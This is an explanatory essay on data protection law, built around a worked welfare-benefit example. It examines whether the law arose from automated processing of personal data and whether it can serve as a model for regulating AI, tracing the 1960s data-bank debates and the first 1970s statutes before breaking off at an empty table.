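# Data protection law as a response to automated processing of personal data, and its limits as a model for regulating AI

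## What data protection law does, and the two claims made about it

Data protection law governs how public offices, companies and other organisations collect, keep and use information about people. By March 2025, most of the world's states had such a law (Greenleaf 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). Many of them call it privacy law. Data protection and privacy do overlap, but data protection law has a more specific purpose than keeping information secret.

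### A benefit claim, on paper and by computer

Suppose a woman applies to her local welfare office for help with the rent. If the office keeps paper records, a caseworker takes her folder from a cabinet. It holds the application form, some payslips, a letter from the landlord and a colleague's note from a home visit two years ago. The caseworker reads them, rings the employer about a payslip that looks odd, and grants the claim. Anyone else who wants to read the folder has to come to the cabinet or ask for a copy.

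In the computer version, the form goes into a database linked to the tax authority and the population register. A program uses her identity number to look up her earnings and address, and finds a second adult registered at the same address. It adds his income to hers and cuts the award. The man is a former partner who moved out in the spring and never notified the register. She receives a letter with a lower figure and no explanation. No data was stolen or leaked, but one office based its decision on an outdated entry in another office's records.

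Almost everything in both versions is personal data, which the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The woman is a data subject, meaning a person the data are about, and so is the former partner, who has no part in the claim. The information need not be intimate or factual, so the colleague's impressions from the home visit count too. Data can also remain personal after the names are deleted. Pierre Dewitte's chapter *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), in a volume edited by Nathalie Smuha, gives the example of a company's staff data with random numbers in place of names. If the data still include gender and hobbies, a reader may be able to identify individual employees.

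The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, here the welfare office. Sometimes a statute names the controller. Otherwise, it is whoever actually makes those decisions, regardless of any contract. Dewitte explains that a company that keeps a backup of its customer records with a cloud provider remains the controller, even though the provider picks the hardware and the security settings. Similarly, a welfare office that hires a contractor to run its database would remain the controller, and the contractor would be a "processor", acting on the office's behalf.

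In the GDPR, "processing" includes collecting, storing, consulting, combining, disclosing and erasing data, with or without a machine, so a caseworker who reads an old note is processing data just as a computer program is. Automated processing means storing, combining, altering or using data by computer. "Automatic processing", the term in older texts, means the same thing.

If the woman thinks the office has mishandled her data, she can complain to a data protection authority, an independent public body that supervises controllers and enforces the law. The GDPR requires every member state to have one.

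### The principles that nearly all these laws share

The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), known as Convention 108, is a treaty on the automatic processing of personal data. Its parties commit to putting a common set of data protection principles into their own law. The GDPR is a directly binding EU law that has applied since May 2018. It covers the processing of personal data by organisations in the Union, and by those outside it that sell to people there or monitor their behaviour. The two texts differ a good deal in length and force, but their principles are similar.

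Both require controllers to process data fairly and lawfully. *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* (Yang and Yan, 2026) lists the GDPR's six lawful grounds for processing, which are consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public tasks and legitimate interests. The last ground lets a controller process data without consent if the data subject's interests do not outweigh its own. A welfare office would normally rely on its public task, but it must still tell the woman what it is doing. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* sets out what a controller must tell people, including its purposes, how long it will keep the data, and the logic of any automated decision-making. A controller that obtained the data elsewhere must also name the source within a month, with some exceptions, including for data it is legally required to obtain.

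Purpose limitation is the rule that a controller may not take data collected for one stated purpose and use them for an incompatible one. The European Commission gives the example of a bank, which may use a client's account data to check whether the client qualifies for a better loan but may not pass the data to insurers without the client's explicit agreement. Judging whether a new use is compatible involves considering, among other things, how closely the purposes are related, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. The link between the tax authority and the welfare office is a harder case than the bank's, because the woman's employer reported her earnings so that the state could tax them. Convention 108 lets a state depart from the principle by law where this is necessary in a democratic society for certain interests, including the state's finances. The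 principle may therefore not stop the link, but it does oblige the state to justify it in legislation.

Under data minimisation, a controller may process only the data it needs for the stated purpose. In another of the Commission's examples, a car-sharing firm may need a customer's name, address and card number, and perhaps to know about a disability, but it does not need to know the customer's racial origin. The same reasoning limits how long data may be stored. A recruitment agency that plans to keep CVs for ten years would be keeping them far longer than it takes to find somebody a job.

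The computer version of the claim most clearly violates the principle of accuracy. Convention 108 requires data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The GDPR adds that the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. An old address does little harm in a mailing list but can cost someone part of the rent when it is used to calculate household income.

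Controllers do not always notice their own errors, so the laws also give people rights of access and correction. Under Convention 108, anyone must be able to find out that an automated file exists, what it is for and who controls it. They must also be able to learn, at reasonable intervals and without excessive cost, what it contains about them, and to have unlawfully processed data corrected or erased. If a request is refused, they must be able to challenge the refusal. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) notes that national rules usually provide for corrections to be passed on, where appropriate, to those who received the original data. This matters a great deal when files are linked, because otherwise the woman could have the register corrected and still lose money at the welfare office.

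Finally, security means protecting the data against loss, destruction and unauthorised access or alteration. The precautions should match the risk, so a file of medical reports needs stronger protection than a list of office telephone numbers.

*Principles underpinning privacy and the protection of personal data*, a 2022 report by the UN special rapporteur Ana Brian Nougrères, compares the wording of seven international documents and discusses much the same principles, along with some others such as consent and proportionality. Its list omits access and correction. The GDPR also leaves these out of its article on principles and treats them as rights of the data subject.

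Data protection laws can share principles and still impose different duties. Sharma, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Local Privacy Laws in a Globalized World*, compared the laws of the EU, California, India, China, Brazil and South Africa by following data from collection to deletion. They found that the same conduct can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. Consent under EU law must be active, while Californian law relies largely on a right to opt out. California also protects data about households, which the other five do not, but its law applies only to businesses of a certain size or kind, so it would not cover the welfare office.

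These laws also share a certain permissiveness. Yang and Yan contrast privacy, a right that keeps others out of a protected zone, with data protection, which assumes that organisations will use personal data and sets the conditions. They compare data protection to traffic regulation. The woman in the example objects that the welfare office used the wrong household, not that it knows her earnings, which it needs to know to pay her.

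### Did computers occasion the law, or determine it?

The historical claim is that data protection law arose as a legal answer to the automated processing of personal data. Yang and Yan make a version of this claim, as does the Future of Privacy Forum's *Why data protection legislation offers a powerful tool for regulating AI*, which dates the law's creation to the 1960s and 1970s and counts the idea of future "thinking machines" among its causes. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on Convention 108 even defines data protection as the safeguards that the law gives people when information about them undergoes "automatic processing".

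The claim that data protection law was a response to automated processing has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that computers prompted the laws, because people became worried when organisations computerised their records, and legislatures acted. This leaves open where the content of the laws came from, which could have been constitutional tradition, administrative practice or whatever compromise would pass. The strong form is that automation determined what the laws cover and require, so that the properties of computers explain the text of the statutes.

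The main argument against the strong form comes from Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*. Jones argues against "technological exceptionalism", the theory that some technologies are so different that their own qualities force a systematic change in the law. If that were right, every culture that adopts the technology should go through the same sequence, in which the technology arrives and strains existing arrangements, lawyers apply the old law and find it inadequate, and new law follows. Jones looks at the printing press, cameras, computers, drones and the internet, and finds their history too varied and too political to fit this sequence.

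The argument does not refute the weak form, since computers could have led every country to legislate, each in its own way. Even if national laws turned out to be very alike, that would not prove the strong form, because legislators read and copy one another's statutes. Bosua, Clifford and colleagues (2025) take something of a middle position in *Data Rights in Transition*. They trace data rights to "socio-technical transformations", which makes the cause a combination of computers and the institutions that adopted them.

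Four kinds of evidence can help decide between these readings: dates, what makes the statutes apply, the reasons the drafters gave, and how well the remedies fit what computers changed.

The dates of data protection laws are the easiest evidence to check, but they prove the least about whether the laws were a response to computers. A law passed before administrative computing began could hardly be a response to it, but a later law might be a response to something else that was happening in the same years. Comparing countries helps a little, because if countries with similar computers legislated decades apart, something besides computers must have determined the timing.

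A law's trigger is the fact that makes it apply. Convention 108, as adopted in 1981, applies to automated files and automatic processing, and covers paper files only if a state chooses to extend its protection to them. The GDPR also applies to automated processing, but it covers paper records too if they belong to a "filing system", meaning a structured set of data that can be searched by specific criteria, such as a cabinet ordered by surname. If the strong form of the claim is right, data protection laws should require automated processing, as the treaty does by default, so defenders of that form have to explain why some laws also cover paper.

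Committee reports, parliamentary debates and explanatory notes record the drafters' reasons. These documents are direct evidence of what people believed they were doing, which dates cannot provide. But drafters write to persuade, and the public may find a new machine a more convincing reason for a law than an old grievance about officials. The documents may also have limited legal standing. For example, the Council of Europe says its own explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

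Whether the law fits the change that computers brought has to be judged one rule at a time. According to the same explanatory report, automated files store far more than manual ones and allow a wider variety of operations at high speed. The benefit claim adds linking at a distance. A duty to send corrections to every recipient responds quite closely to that change. A right to read one's own file does not depend on it, because the woman would have had good reason to see the colleague's note when it was still on paper. The strong form is more plausible if most of the remedies resemble the duty to send on corrections. If most would have made equal sense for paper files, computers may have prompted lawmakers to write down standards of fair administration that had little to do with computing.

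### What it would mean for the law to be a model

The template claim is that data protection law is a good model for laws on AI and other fast-moving technology. The Future of Privacy Forum comes close to this claim when it suggests that AI law could be seen as the "next generation of data protection law".

The template claim is easily confused with the claim that data protection law already applies to AI. If the welfare office replaced its program with a system trained on past claims, the GDPR would govern the personal data used in training and in each new decision, without any legislature having to borrow from it. In a University of Oxford podcast (2025), the law professor Ignacio Cofone distinguishes the two. He says data are a good "pressure point" for regulating AI. He also says lawmakers can learn from the mistakes they made in regulating data, which is the point that bears on the template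 claim.

"Model" can mean at least three things here. One is a source of principles. A law on AI might adopt purpose limitation, accuracy or the right to an explanation of how a decision was reached. Whether these principles work for AI depends on the technology. *AI Meets the GDPR* identifies friction between most AI systems and several of the GDPR's principles, including data minimisation. That principle conflicts with the aims of developers who want as much training data as they can get.

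The law can also be a source of legal machinery, meaning the bodies and procedures that put principles into effect. The GDPR has impact assessments, compulsory records, a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches, and independent authorities that can investigate and punish. A legislature could copy all of this for AI but use it to enforce different principles, such as product safety or the reliability of medical devices. It could also adopt the GDPR's principles and leave enforcement to the ordinary courts. Evidence about one choice is of little use in judging the other. For example, an authority with too few staff is a reason to doubt the machinery but not the principle of accuracy.

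In the remaining sense, data protection law is a record of how law keeps pace with technology. Much of the interest lies in technology-neutral rules, which lawmakers word so that they do not depend on any particular technique. The drafters of Convention 108 chose a fairly general definition of automatic processing because they expected the technology to change. Open-ended rules last longer but, as Dewitte's chapter points out, people have a harder time knowing what they require. Lawmakers can also leave the general rules unchanged and add detail in separate documents. The Council of Europe has preferred non-binding recommendations for particular sectors to amending its treaty, because recommendations are easier to draw up and adapt. Jones would question the whole idea that law runs after technology, and thinks that lawyers who accept it resign themselves to a degree of irrelevance.

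*Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (2023) looks to the GDPR for lessons that carry over to AI, and these may well include warnings about what has not worked. Anyone who recommends data protection law as a source of experience needs to show only that regulating AI is enough like regulating the processing of personal data for the lessons to apply. Recommending the law's principles or machinery requires evidence that they work and would still work on AI systems whose dangers may have little to do with personal data.

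## 1965 to 1973: Government data banks and the demand for rules

By the 1960s, governments were handling far more records about people than they had before the Second World War. Many European countries had introduced broad social reforms, and *The Emergence of Data Protection Law* (2019), a book chapter, points out that administering them required a great deal of data about citizens. By the early 1950s, the United States had four times as many income-tax returns to process as before the war, and more than 35 times as many Social Security payments, according to *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), an advisory committee's report to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW).

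Computers offered a way to cope. Banks and insurers were among the first to benefit because their records were mostly numbers, which early machines handled better than text. Governments first used computers for research and planning, then brought them into daily administration around the mid-1960s. The HEW committee found motives besides necessity: a manager who had paid for a computer had good reason to load as much work onto it as possible, and some organisations kept their machines running at a loss for prestige.

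Computers arrived in West Germany along with a new enthusiasm for planning, according to *The Politics of Personal Information*, Frohman's history of surveillance and privacy in the country. In 1966, federal and state police officials called for a national criminal information system. The Labour Ministry was building a social database, and by the end of the decade civil servants were drafting a plan to automate the local population registers and link them through a national identity number.

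Plans like this alarmed people in several countries. Critics feared that a central "data bank", the period's term for a large computerised collection of records, would let the state compile "crib-to-grave dossiers". An identity number would make this easier by linking a person's records across different files. Censuses around 1970 caused further alarm, partly because they used automation and partly because the questions seemed intrusive. People had objected to prying census-takers long before computers existed, so not all of this anxiety was about computers.

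Popular books added to the worry. Flow's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022) counts Vance Packard's *The Naked Society* (1964), Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) and Arthur Miller's *The Assault on Privacy* (1971) among the most influential.

### The National Data Center

The main American dispute was over a project its sponsors saw as a service to economists. In April 1965, a committee under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles recommended that the federal government set up a centre to preserve its agencies' data and make them available to researchers. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) describes the frustration behind the proposal. Twenty agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers had trouble even finding out what data existed, although the public had paid for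 them.

The centre was to give researchers totals and other results, not information about named people. To be of much use, though, it had to connect records from different agencies. An economist studying how wages affect housing, for example, needs wage and housing data for the same household. Edgar Dunn, a consultant whom the Bureau of the Budget hired to review the idea, called this linking "the paramount need". But a file linked for research also contains most of what somebody would need to compile a dossier. Chartrand (1968), in *The Federal Data Center*, a Library of Congress report on the dispute, quotes Dunn's admission that using such detailed data would place "severe strains" on the rules against disclosing information about individuals.

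Cornelius Gallagher, a congressman from New Jersey, chaired a House subcommittee on the invasion of privacy and held hearings on the proposal in 1966. He said he wanted to create "a climate of concern". The subcommittee recognised that nobody had yet proposed a data bank on individuals, but many people saw the centre as a first step towards one. In October 1966 a task force under Carl Kaysen, of the Institute for Advanced Study at Princeton, recommended the centre again. Its members agreed unanimously that nobody should be able to use the data in a way that violated anyone's privacy. Gallagher was not satisfied and asked whether the centre would need to identify individuals, and whether it could become a "Big Brother" dossier centre, by design or by accident.

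The two sides were partly worried about different people. Several participants pointed out that the centre would be hard to break into, because an intruder would need a machine, a code book, a set of instructions and a technician. But a government would have all four, and Representative Jackson Betts of Ohio feared that "an overzealous bureaucrat or autocratic government" would use the centre against its critics.

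By May 1968 the project had stalled. *AMERICANS ON FILE*, a newspaper report from that month, notes that five government reports in two years had favoured it, and gives Gallagher most of the credit for stopping it. The government never built the centre. Kraus connects the dispute with the Privacy Act of 1974, the federal law on records that government agencies hold about people. But according to *When the State Chooses Not to See* (Bassney and Clemens, 2023), private organisations that could already monitor people and combine data about them expanded to fill the gap.

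The dispute is good evidence for the weak form of the historical claim, that computers prompted the laws. The government already had the data, and the project's opponents objected to combining them by computer. But they wanted to stop a project, which is different from writing rules for existing data banks.

### Westin and the right to see one's file

Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* contains an early sketch of such rules. The book is famous for defining privacy as the claim of individuals, groups or institutions to control when, how and to what extent others learn about them. *The Right of Access to Personal Data* (Mahieu, 2021) shows that the privacy questions in Westin's book mostly concern wiretapping, lie detectors, personality tests and other new methods of surveillance. Computerised records are one topic in one chapter, and the right to see one's own file takes up two pages.

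Westin proposed that the law should treat personal information as property. Mahieu argues that the purpose was not to create a market in data. The US Constitution protects property through due process, which roughly means that the state must follow a fair procedure before taking something from someone. If personal information were property, people would have a right to know when it went into a file, to examine the file, to challenge its accuracy and to have the challenge recorded. In some cases they could have the information deleted. Westin also thought that record keepers would be more careful if they knew that people could see their own files.

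In 1972 Westin and Michael Baker developed the due process argument at length in *Databanks in a Free Society*, by then treating due process as a principle separate from privacy. Westin derived the right to see and challenge a file, which is central to nearly all data protection laws, from a much older idea about fair procedure. This counts against the strong form of the historical claim, that the properties of computers determined what the laws require. The argument probably spread to Europe as well. Mahieu notes that *Privacy and Freedom* was a primary reference in the development of the first German and Dutch laws.

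### How the HEW committee changed its mind

In the early 1970s Elliot Richardson, then secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, set up a committee to study how automated records about people might cause harm and which safeguards could prevent it. Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute, was its chairman when it reported. The members included Arthur Miller, who wrote *The Assault on Privacy*, and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Others were two state legislators, a union official, social service administrators and people who had run large data systems, including a nationwide credit-bureau network.

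When the committee first met in the spring of 1972, many members, and probably most, felt no urgency. Some thought better access controls would deal with any danger. Others were enthusiastic about what large data networks could do for people in all social classes. Over the following months they heard more than 100 witnesses from over 50 organisations, and they came to agree that the country needed new legislation.

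This story comes from the committee's own preface, and a committee has an interest in presenting its conclusions as hard-won. The story is still plausible, because several members earned their living from the systems in question. The members also read reports by similar bodies in Canada, Britain and Sweden, so any resemblance between the American proposals and laws elsewhere could be due to those reports as much as to the nature of computers.

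### Three effects of computerised records

The committee identified three effects of computers on record keeping. One was that organisations could process far more data, but they also tended to become rigid. A clerk with a paper file can note an unusual circumstance in the margin, whereas a computer record holds only what its designers planned for. In France, a computer centre that paid family allowances to 700,000 families in the Paris area could not cope when the rates changed for certain groups, and its managers had to go back to manual processing to clear the backlog.

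Computers also made it much easier to access records within and between organisations. The committee's best example is the National Driver Register, which listed people whose driving licences a state had refused or withdrawn. Before the register existed, a state had to ask every other state about an applicant, so it usually checked only suspicious cases. With the register, it could send a single query and get an answer within 24 hours, and most states found it cheaper to check everyone than to pick out the suspicious applications.

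Checking everyone produced many false matches. The computer found about 5,000 possible matches a day, which staff reduced to about 500 probable ones. Roughly a quarter of these were wrong, so about 125 people a day might have to prove that they had not lost their licences. At least one state put the whole burden of proof on the applicant. The committee called this "dragnet" behaviour. Although the register had a good purpose, it caused harm because searching it had become so easy.

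Easy access also let mistakes spread. When a police department reported an arrest to the FBI's National Crime Information Center, other agencies could see it at once. In some states, employers and the bodies that license plumbers or barbers could too. If the case later ended without a conviction, the center had no way to ensure that everyone who had seen the arrest record found out.

The remaining effect was that technicians became record keepers. They knew about data processing, but perhaps little about welfare or medicine, and often met neither the people who supplied the data nor those who used them. The committee worried that they would treat questions of social policy as questions of efficiency. For example, a universal identity number would make records easier for a technician to update and reduce mistakes in matching them. But it would also let every organisation that wanted to control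 some group of people know when a member of that group had been in contact with any of the other organisations. The committee opposed introducing such a number and wanted to restrict the use of the Social Security number, which was turning into one.

A health system on an Indian reservation in the Southwest showed how the three effects could combine. It held records on about 14,000 people, many of them poor and in bad health, and the committee readily accepted that it helped them. But whenever a patient came in for any reason, the doctor's screen or printout showed every scheduled test the patient had missed, and the doctor could press the patient to have them. The committee thought the same design would be coercive if less benevolent people ran it.

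It concluded overall that record-keeping systems could now affect people much more easily than people could affect the systems. Someone who dislikes a bank's records can sometimes move the account to another bank, but a welfare claimant usually has no other agency to apply to.

### The five principles

The committee proposed a federal "Code of Fair Information Practice" based on five principles. The committee did not say which effect each principle was meant to address, and some address more than one, but the main connections are fairly clear.

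| Principle | Effect it mainly answers | How it answers it |
|---|---|---|
| No system of records about people may be secret. | Capacity | Organisations can keep many more files, including files on people who have never heard of them, so they must announce what they keep. |
| People must be able to find out what a record says about them and how it is used. | Technicians as record keepers | Those who run the files rarely meet the people in them, so people need a formal way to ask. |
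| People must be able to prevent data obtained for one purpose from serving another without their consent. | Access | Data can pass between offices cheaply, so the law puts back a barrier that distance and expense used to provide. |
| People must be able to correct or amend a record. | Capacity | A rigid system leaves no room for an explanation unless somebody has to make room for it. |
| Organisations must ensure that data are reliable for their intended use, and take precautions against misuse. | Technicians as record keepers | Somebody has to answer for the quality and safety of the data, even if the work is in the hands of specialists. |

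The detailed requirements address computers more directly than the principles do. An organisation would have to log every access to and use of the data, including who received them. If it disagreed with a person about a correction, it would have to record the person's version and include it whenever it disclosed the disputed data. These duties make sense when copies spread quickly and widely, as they did from the crime center.

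The five principles apply almost as well to paper records. The Social Security Administration already let people see their earnings records and have mistakes corrected, and the committee cited this as proof that its safeguards were practical. It also traced the rule against using data for a new purpose to democratic governments' long effort to keep administrative, statistical and intelligence records apart and to use each kind only for its own purpose. The committee said that its recommendations "could wisely be applied" to manual files. Its reasons were that computers make some old problems worse and add others, and that automated and manual systems are not always easy to tell apart. The report therefore supports the weak form of the historical claim well but gives little support to the strong form.

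The committee rejected the idea of a federal agency to license or regulate all automated systems, because it thought one would be complicated and costly and might delay useful applications. It preferred criminal penalties and lawsuits, including class actions for damages. A person with a grievance would therefore have had rights but no general regulator to complain to, whereas the GDPR provides for data protection authorities that take complaints.

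### Whether data protection is the old right to privacy

One objection to the historical claim is that these laws are just the right to privacy renamed. Lawyers commonly trace that right to *The Right to Privacy*, an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. As Yang and Yan recount, they were reacting to an intrusive press. They proposed a right that would protect people's dignity by keeping others out of their private lives. It did not protect anything outside private life, and American courts still routinely reject claims over information that someone has already disclosed, even to a few people.

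A right of this kind would do little for the welfare claimant, who applied to the office herself and whose home nobody pried into. The HEW committee saw much the same problem. Dictionaries define privacy as seclusion or secrecy, but organisations keep records so that somebody can read them. The committee also doubted that judges would develop general rules about records from privacy cases, because few people can afford to sue a large organisation and many never discover that a record caused their problem. It kept the word "privacy" but changed its meaning. Because a record usually serves both the organisation and the person, the committee argued, neither should decide alone what goes into it or what happens to it, a principle it called "mutuality".

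Yang and Yan answer the objection with their contrast between keeping others out and setting conditions for use. They cite Siegbert Alber, an advocate general at the EU's Court of Justice, who observed in 2000 that data protection would be unnecessary if the law began with a general ban on processing. They also rely on Gloria González Fuster's 2014 history of data protection in the EU, which found that Europe's early national laws rarely referred to anything like privacy. According to González Fuster, later writers came to equate data protection with privacy largely through mistranslation and misunderstanding.

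Frohman objects that González Fuster can separate data protection from privacy so cleanly only by not asking which concrete rights data protection is supposed to serve. In West Germany, protections for private life and for personal data rested on the same constitutional principles, including human dignity and the free development of the personality.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a law can serve an old value with new rules. González Fuster is mainly concerned with what the laws called themselves, Yang and Yan with how they work, and Frohman with what they are for. The weak form of the historical claim holds despite the objection, because the new rules covered the use of records, where the old right to privacy offered little help, and because people demanded them when organisations computerised those records. The strong form gains little support from this, since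 the values were older than the computers. The United States and Europe also used similar computers, yet influential American scholars treated the problem as one of privacy, while European lawmakers mostly did not.

### What computers added to the paper file

A harder objection is that the laws were a response to the power of large organisations, which had long exercised it through paper files. Pohle's *Zu den gesellschaftlichen Auswirkungen zunehmender Verdatung und Automation*, a paper on the early German debate, gives good reasons to take this objection seriously. An organisation cannot deal with a whole person, so it bases its decisions on a model built from selected facts. The organisation chooses the facts, but the person suffers if they are wrong or out of date. The German writers of the 1970s whom Pohle discusses saw data protection as a way to make organisations accountable to society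 for this power. They also meant it to protect groups and democratic institutions, such as parliaments that might lose influence to better-informed administrations.

Limits on what the powerful may do with information are older than computers. Pohle's examples include the medical secrecy of the Hippocratic oath, the seal of the confessional, which the Church made a duty in 1215, and secrecy rules for banks, post and taxes from the 17th century onward. Frohman, too, denies that computers brought a "fundamental discontinuity" to West German administration. Officials used them to try to solve problems they had been working on for decades, and designers modelled the computer systems partly on paper filing systems.

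Yet both historians also give computers an important role. Pohle thinks disputes over automating law and administration set off the German debate, perhaps even more than the American discussion of privacy did. Hesse, the West German state that passed the first data protection law in 1970, was planning to computerise its whole administration by 1980, and the plan included a warning about "technocratic" forms of rule. Frohman calls the project to link the population registers the direct catalyst for the later federal law.

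In Frohman's account, paper had strictly limited how much a large organisation could collect, and most of what it did collect stayed in local offices. Computers could bring together facts that people had disclosed in separate settings. A person may have had good reason to give each fact to the office that asked for it, and still be harmed when another office reads them together. Computers also made searches easier, as the driver register shows. A state could always have checked every applicant by post, but it had no reason to go to the trouble until a search took almost no effort.

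In 1973 much of this had not yet happened. The HEW committee thought that hardly any organisation, and probably none outside government, could compile dossiers from unrelated systems, because the files had different structures and often lacked the details needed to match people reliably. Computers could even make records harder to search, since a private detective might find it too expensive to have someone write a program to search a credit bureau's files. Legislators were therefore responding partly to what they expected computers to do.

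The weak form of the claim survives this objection too, but it has to include the organisations, because the automation of large bureaucracies prompted the laws, not the computer by itself. Paper files had given officials power over people for generations, yet the HEW committee found no body of American law that gave people general rights over the records kept about them. The objection is more damaging to the strong form, because the rights to see a file and dispute it address a problem that officials could also cause with paper files.

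Some demands did depend on automation. In 1970 the German lawyer Adalbert Podlech argued that when a computer applies a legal provision, the program is the text actually in force. He concluded that the state should have to publish the program, and that courts should be able to review it as they would a statute. The HEW committee's five principles are all about records, and none of them would have let the welfare claimant read the program that added a former partner's income to hers.

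## 1970 to 1979: The first statutes and what they regulated

Hesse passed its data protection law on 7 October 1970, more than a year before the HEW committee first met. Sweden followed in 1973, the United States in 1974, West Germany as a whole in 1977 and France in 1978. All five legislatures were dealing with much the same computers, so if the strong form of the historical claim is right, their statutes should largely cover the same records and impose the same duties.

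### Hesse and the state's own computers

Hesse adopted a long-term development plan in 1965 and began collecting data on a large scale to support it. *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019), a book chapter, describes the hope that computers would let policymakers replace intuition with conclusions drawn from all the relevant data. In December 1969 the state parliament passed a law creating a central computing office and regional computing centres for state and local authorities to share.

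There was a practical case for integrating government records. Each branch of the administration had been gathering its own information, so a citizen's name, address and date of birth sat in well over 100 separate card indexes. In an integrated system, one office could store these details and every authorised office could retrieve them. But *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht* (1972), the first annual report of Hesse's data protection commissioner, points out that the division into departments had also been a barrier to the state's "omniscience". Once offices shared their data, citizens could no longer tell where their answers went or why.

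People in Hesse also worried that a government with data banks would know far more than the parliament that was supposed to control it. Hassemer recalls in *Über die absehbare Zukunft des Datenschutzes* that the government was determined to modernise but did not want to take on so much more power without a counterweight.

The resulting Act had 17 sections. *Datenschutz*, or data protection, applied to everything the state's public bodies stored on computers, the documents they prepared for machine processing and the results, whether or not the data were about a person. The main duty was to collect, pass on and store the data so that unauthorised people could not see, change, retrieve or destroy them, which today would count as data security. In *50th Anniversary of Data Protection*, Hendrik and Ulrich Seidel conclude that the Act was about protecting the data themselves, and credit Ulrich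 Seidel with the broader idea of protecting people's privacy.

That describes the main duty fairly but leaves out much of the Act. People could have incorrect data about themselves corrected. Parliament, its party groups and local councils could demand information from the computing centres, as long as it revealed nothing about individuals. Parliament also elected a commissioner, who took instructions from nobody. The commissioner monitored how authorities handled citizens' data and whether computers were shifting power between parliament and government, or between the state and its municipalities. In the report for 1982, the commissioner still insisted that effective data protection was inseparable from the question of who in society has which information.

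The commissioner could demand answers from any authority but could not give it orders. The 1972 report defends this arrangement on the grounds that an official with the power to give orders would belong to the executive, answer to a ministry, and so become part of the apparatus under inspection. Critics thought a commissioner without such powers would achieve little. The report replies that the ministries had so far taken the commissioner's suggestions seriously, although this was the office's own judgement after less than ten months of work.

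The Act did not cover private companies. The state could not override federal law, and a company could easily have avoided rules that applied only within the state.

### Permission before processing in Sweden

Sweden's Data Act of May 1973, which took full effect in July 1974, covered companies as well as public offices, but only if they kept personal data on a computer. *Delbetaenkning om offentlige registre*, a Danish government committee's report from the mid-1970s, links the law more to public access to official documents than to technology. Swedish law let anyone read almost any document held by the public administration, with few exceptions for personal matters. The courts interpreted this right to cover computer registers and even copies of whole registers. Businesses had used it to build registers of the entire population for advertising and credit checks. The committee therefore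 found it natural that Sweden was the first country to pass a general data law.

The Swedish law required anyone starting a computer register to get a permit from a new authority, the Data Inspection Board. Applicants had to state the register's purpose on a form with 11 annexes. The annexes covered where the data came from, how the computer would process them, who would receive them, and how the keeper would handle people's requests to see their data, corrections, deletion and security.

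The Board had to grant permission unless it had reason to expect an undue intrusion on privacy. It considered the kind and amount of data and how the people in the register felt about it. If it granted permission, it fixed the register's purpose and contents, and added rules on matters such as collection, disclosure and storage where privacy required them. Parliament had supplied only the general test, and the Board wrote the rules for each system after learning how that system worked.

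Private keepers could not normally get a permit to hold registers of people's convictions or illnesses, and only political and religious associations could readily get one to record political or religious beliefs. Anyone who started a register without a permit committed a crime. But registers that parliament or the government had decided to create needed no permit, only an advisory opinion from the Board. Applicants could also appeal the Board's decisions to the government.

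Sending data abroad for computer processing required a separate permit. This was meant to prevent "data flight", where a company escaped the law by using a computer in another country. About 60 Swedish companies were already having data processed abroad, many of them in Denmark and Norway. The Danish committee suspected that people would keep their right to see their data even if it was processed abroad, because the Swedish company would still have to answer them.

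### Three laws that reached beyond the computer

Congress passed the US Privacy Act in December 1974 and took most of its content from the HEW committee's principles. The Act applies to a federal agency's "system of records", a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. This definition covers a drawer of folders filed by surname as well as a magnetic tape. Agencies must publish a notice of each system, keep only relevant and necessary information, and let people see their records and ask for changes. They may not disclose a record without the person's written consent, except in certain cases, such as "routine uses" that are compatible with the purpose of collection.

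The Act does not cover private companies or most state and local offices, and it protects only citizens and permanent residents. The Senate had wanted a permanent federal privacy body, but the final Act created a temporary study commission and left people to enforce their rights in court.

West Germany's federal law, *Gesetz zum Schutz vor Mißbrauch personenbezogener Daten bei der Datenverarbeitung* (1977), covered both federal offices and private companies. It applied to personal data in a "file", a uniformly structured collection that can be sorted by one set of characteristics and then re-sorted and evaluated by another, whatever the technique. A card index could meet this definition, but ordinary dossiers did not unless a machine could re-sort and evaluate them. If the welfare office from the benefit claim had been federal, the law would have covered its database but not the paper folder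 with the colleague's note from the home visit.

The law also treated some manual files more leniently. Only the security rules applied to data that an organisation processed by hand and did not intend to pass on. A company had to appoint a data protection officer if at least five employees regularly worked on automated processing of personal data, or at least 20 if the processing was not automated.

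The federal law formally banned processing personal data unless a legal rule or the person's written consent allowed it, but the exceptions were broad. A public office could store whatever it needed for its lawful tasks. A company could store data for a contract, or for its "legitimate interests" if it had no reason to think that this would harm interests of the person that deserved protection. The GDPR now contains a very similar test. People had rights to see, correct, block and sometimes delete their data, but they might have to pay to see it, and the police and intelligence services did not have to answer their requests. A federal commissioner supervised federal offices and could object to what they did. State authorities supervised companies, mostly after a complaint.

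In the early 1970s France's national statistics institute was working on SAFARI, a system that would have let government departments link their files through a single identity number for each person. *Le Monde* revealed the project in March 1974, in an article by Philippe Boucher whose headline called it a hunt for the French. After the resulting scandal, the government appointed a commission to propose safeguards, and its work led to the law of 6 January 1978 on computers, files and freedoms.

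The law mainly governed automated processing of data about named people. Before setting up a system, a public body had to obtain an opinion from a new independent commission, the CNIL. The public body could override a negative opinion only with the consent of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. Most private organisations just had to file a declaration. The law also restricted decisions made by computer. Several of its rules, including those on sensitive data and access, applied to manual files too.

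### Testing the strong form

| Statute | What brings a record under it | Main duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
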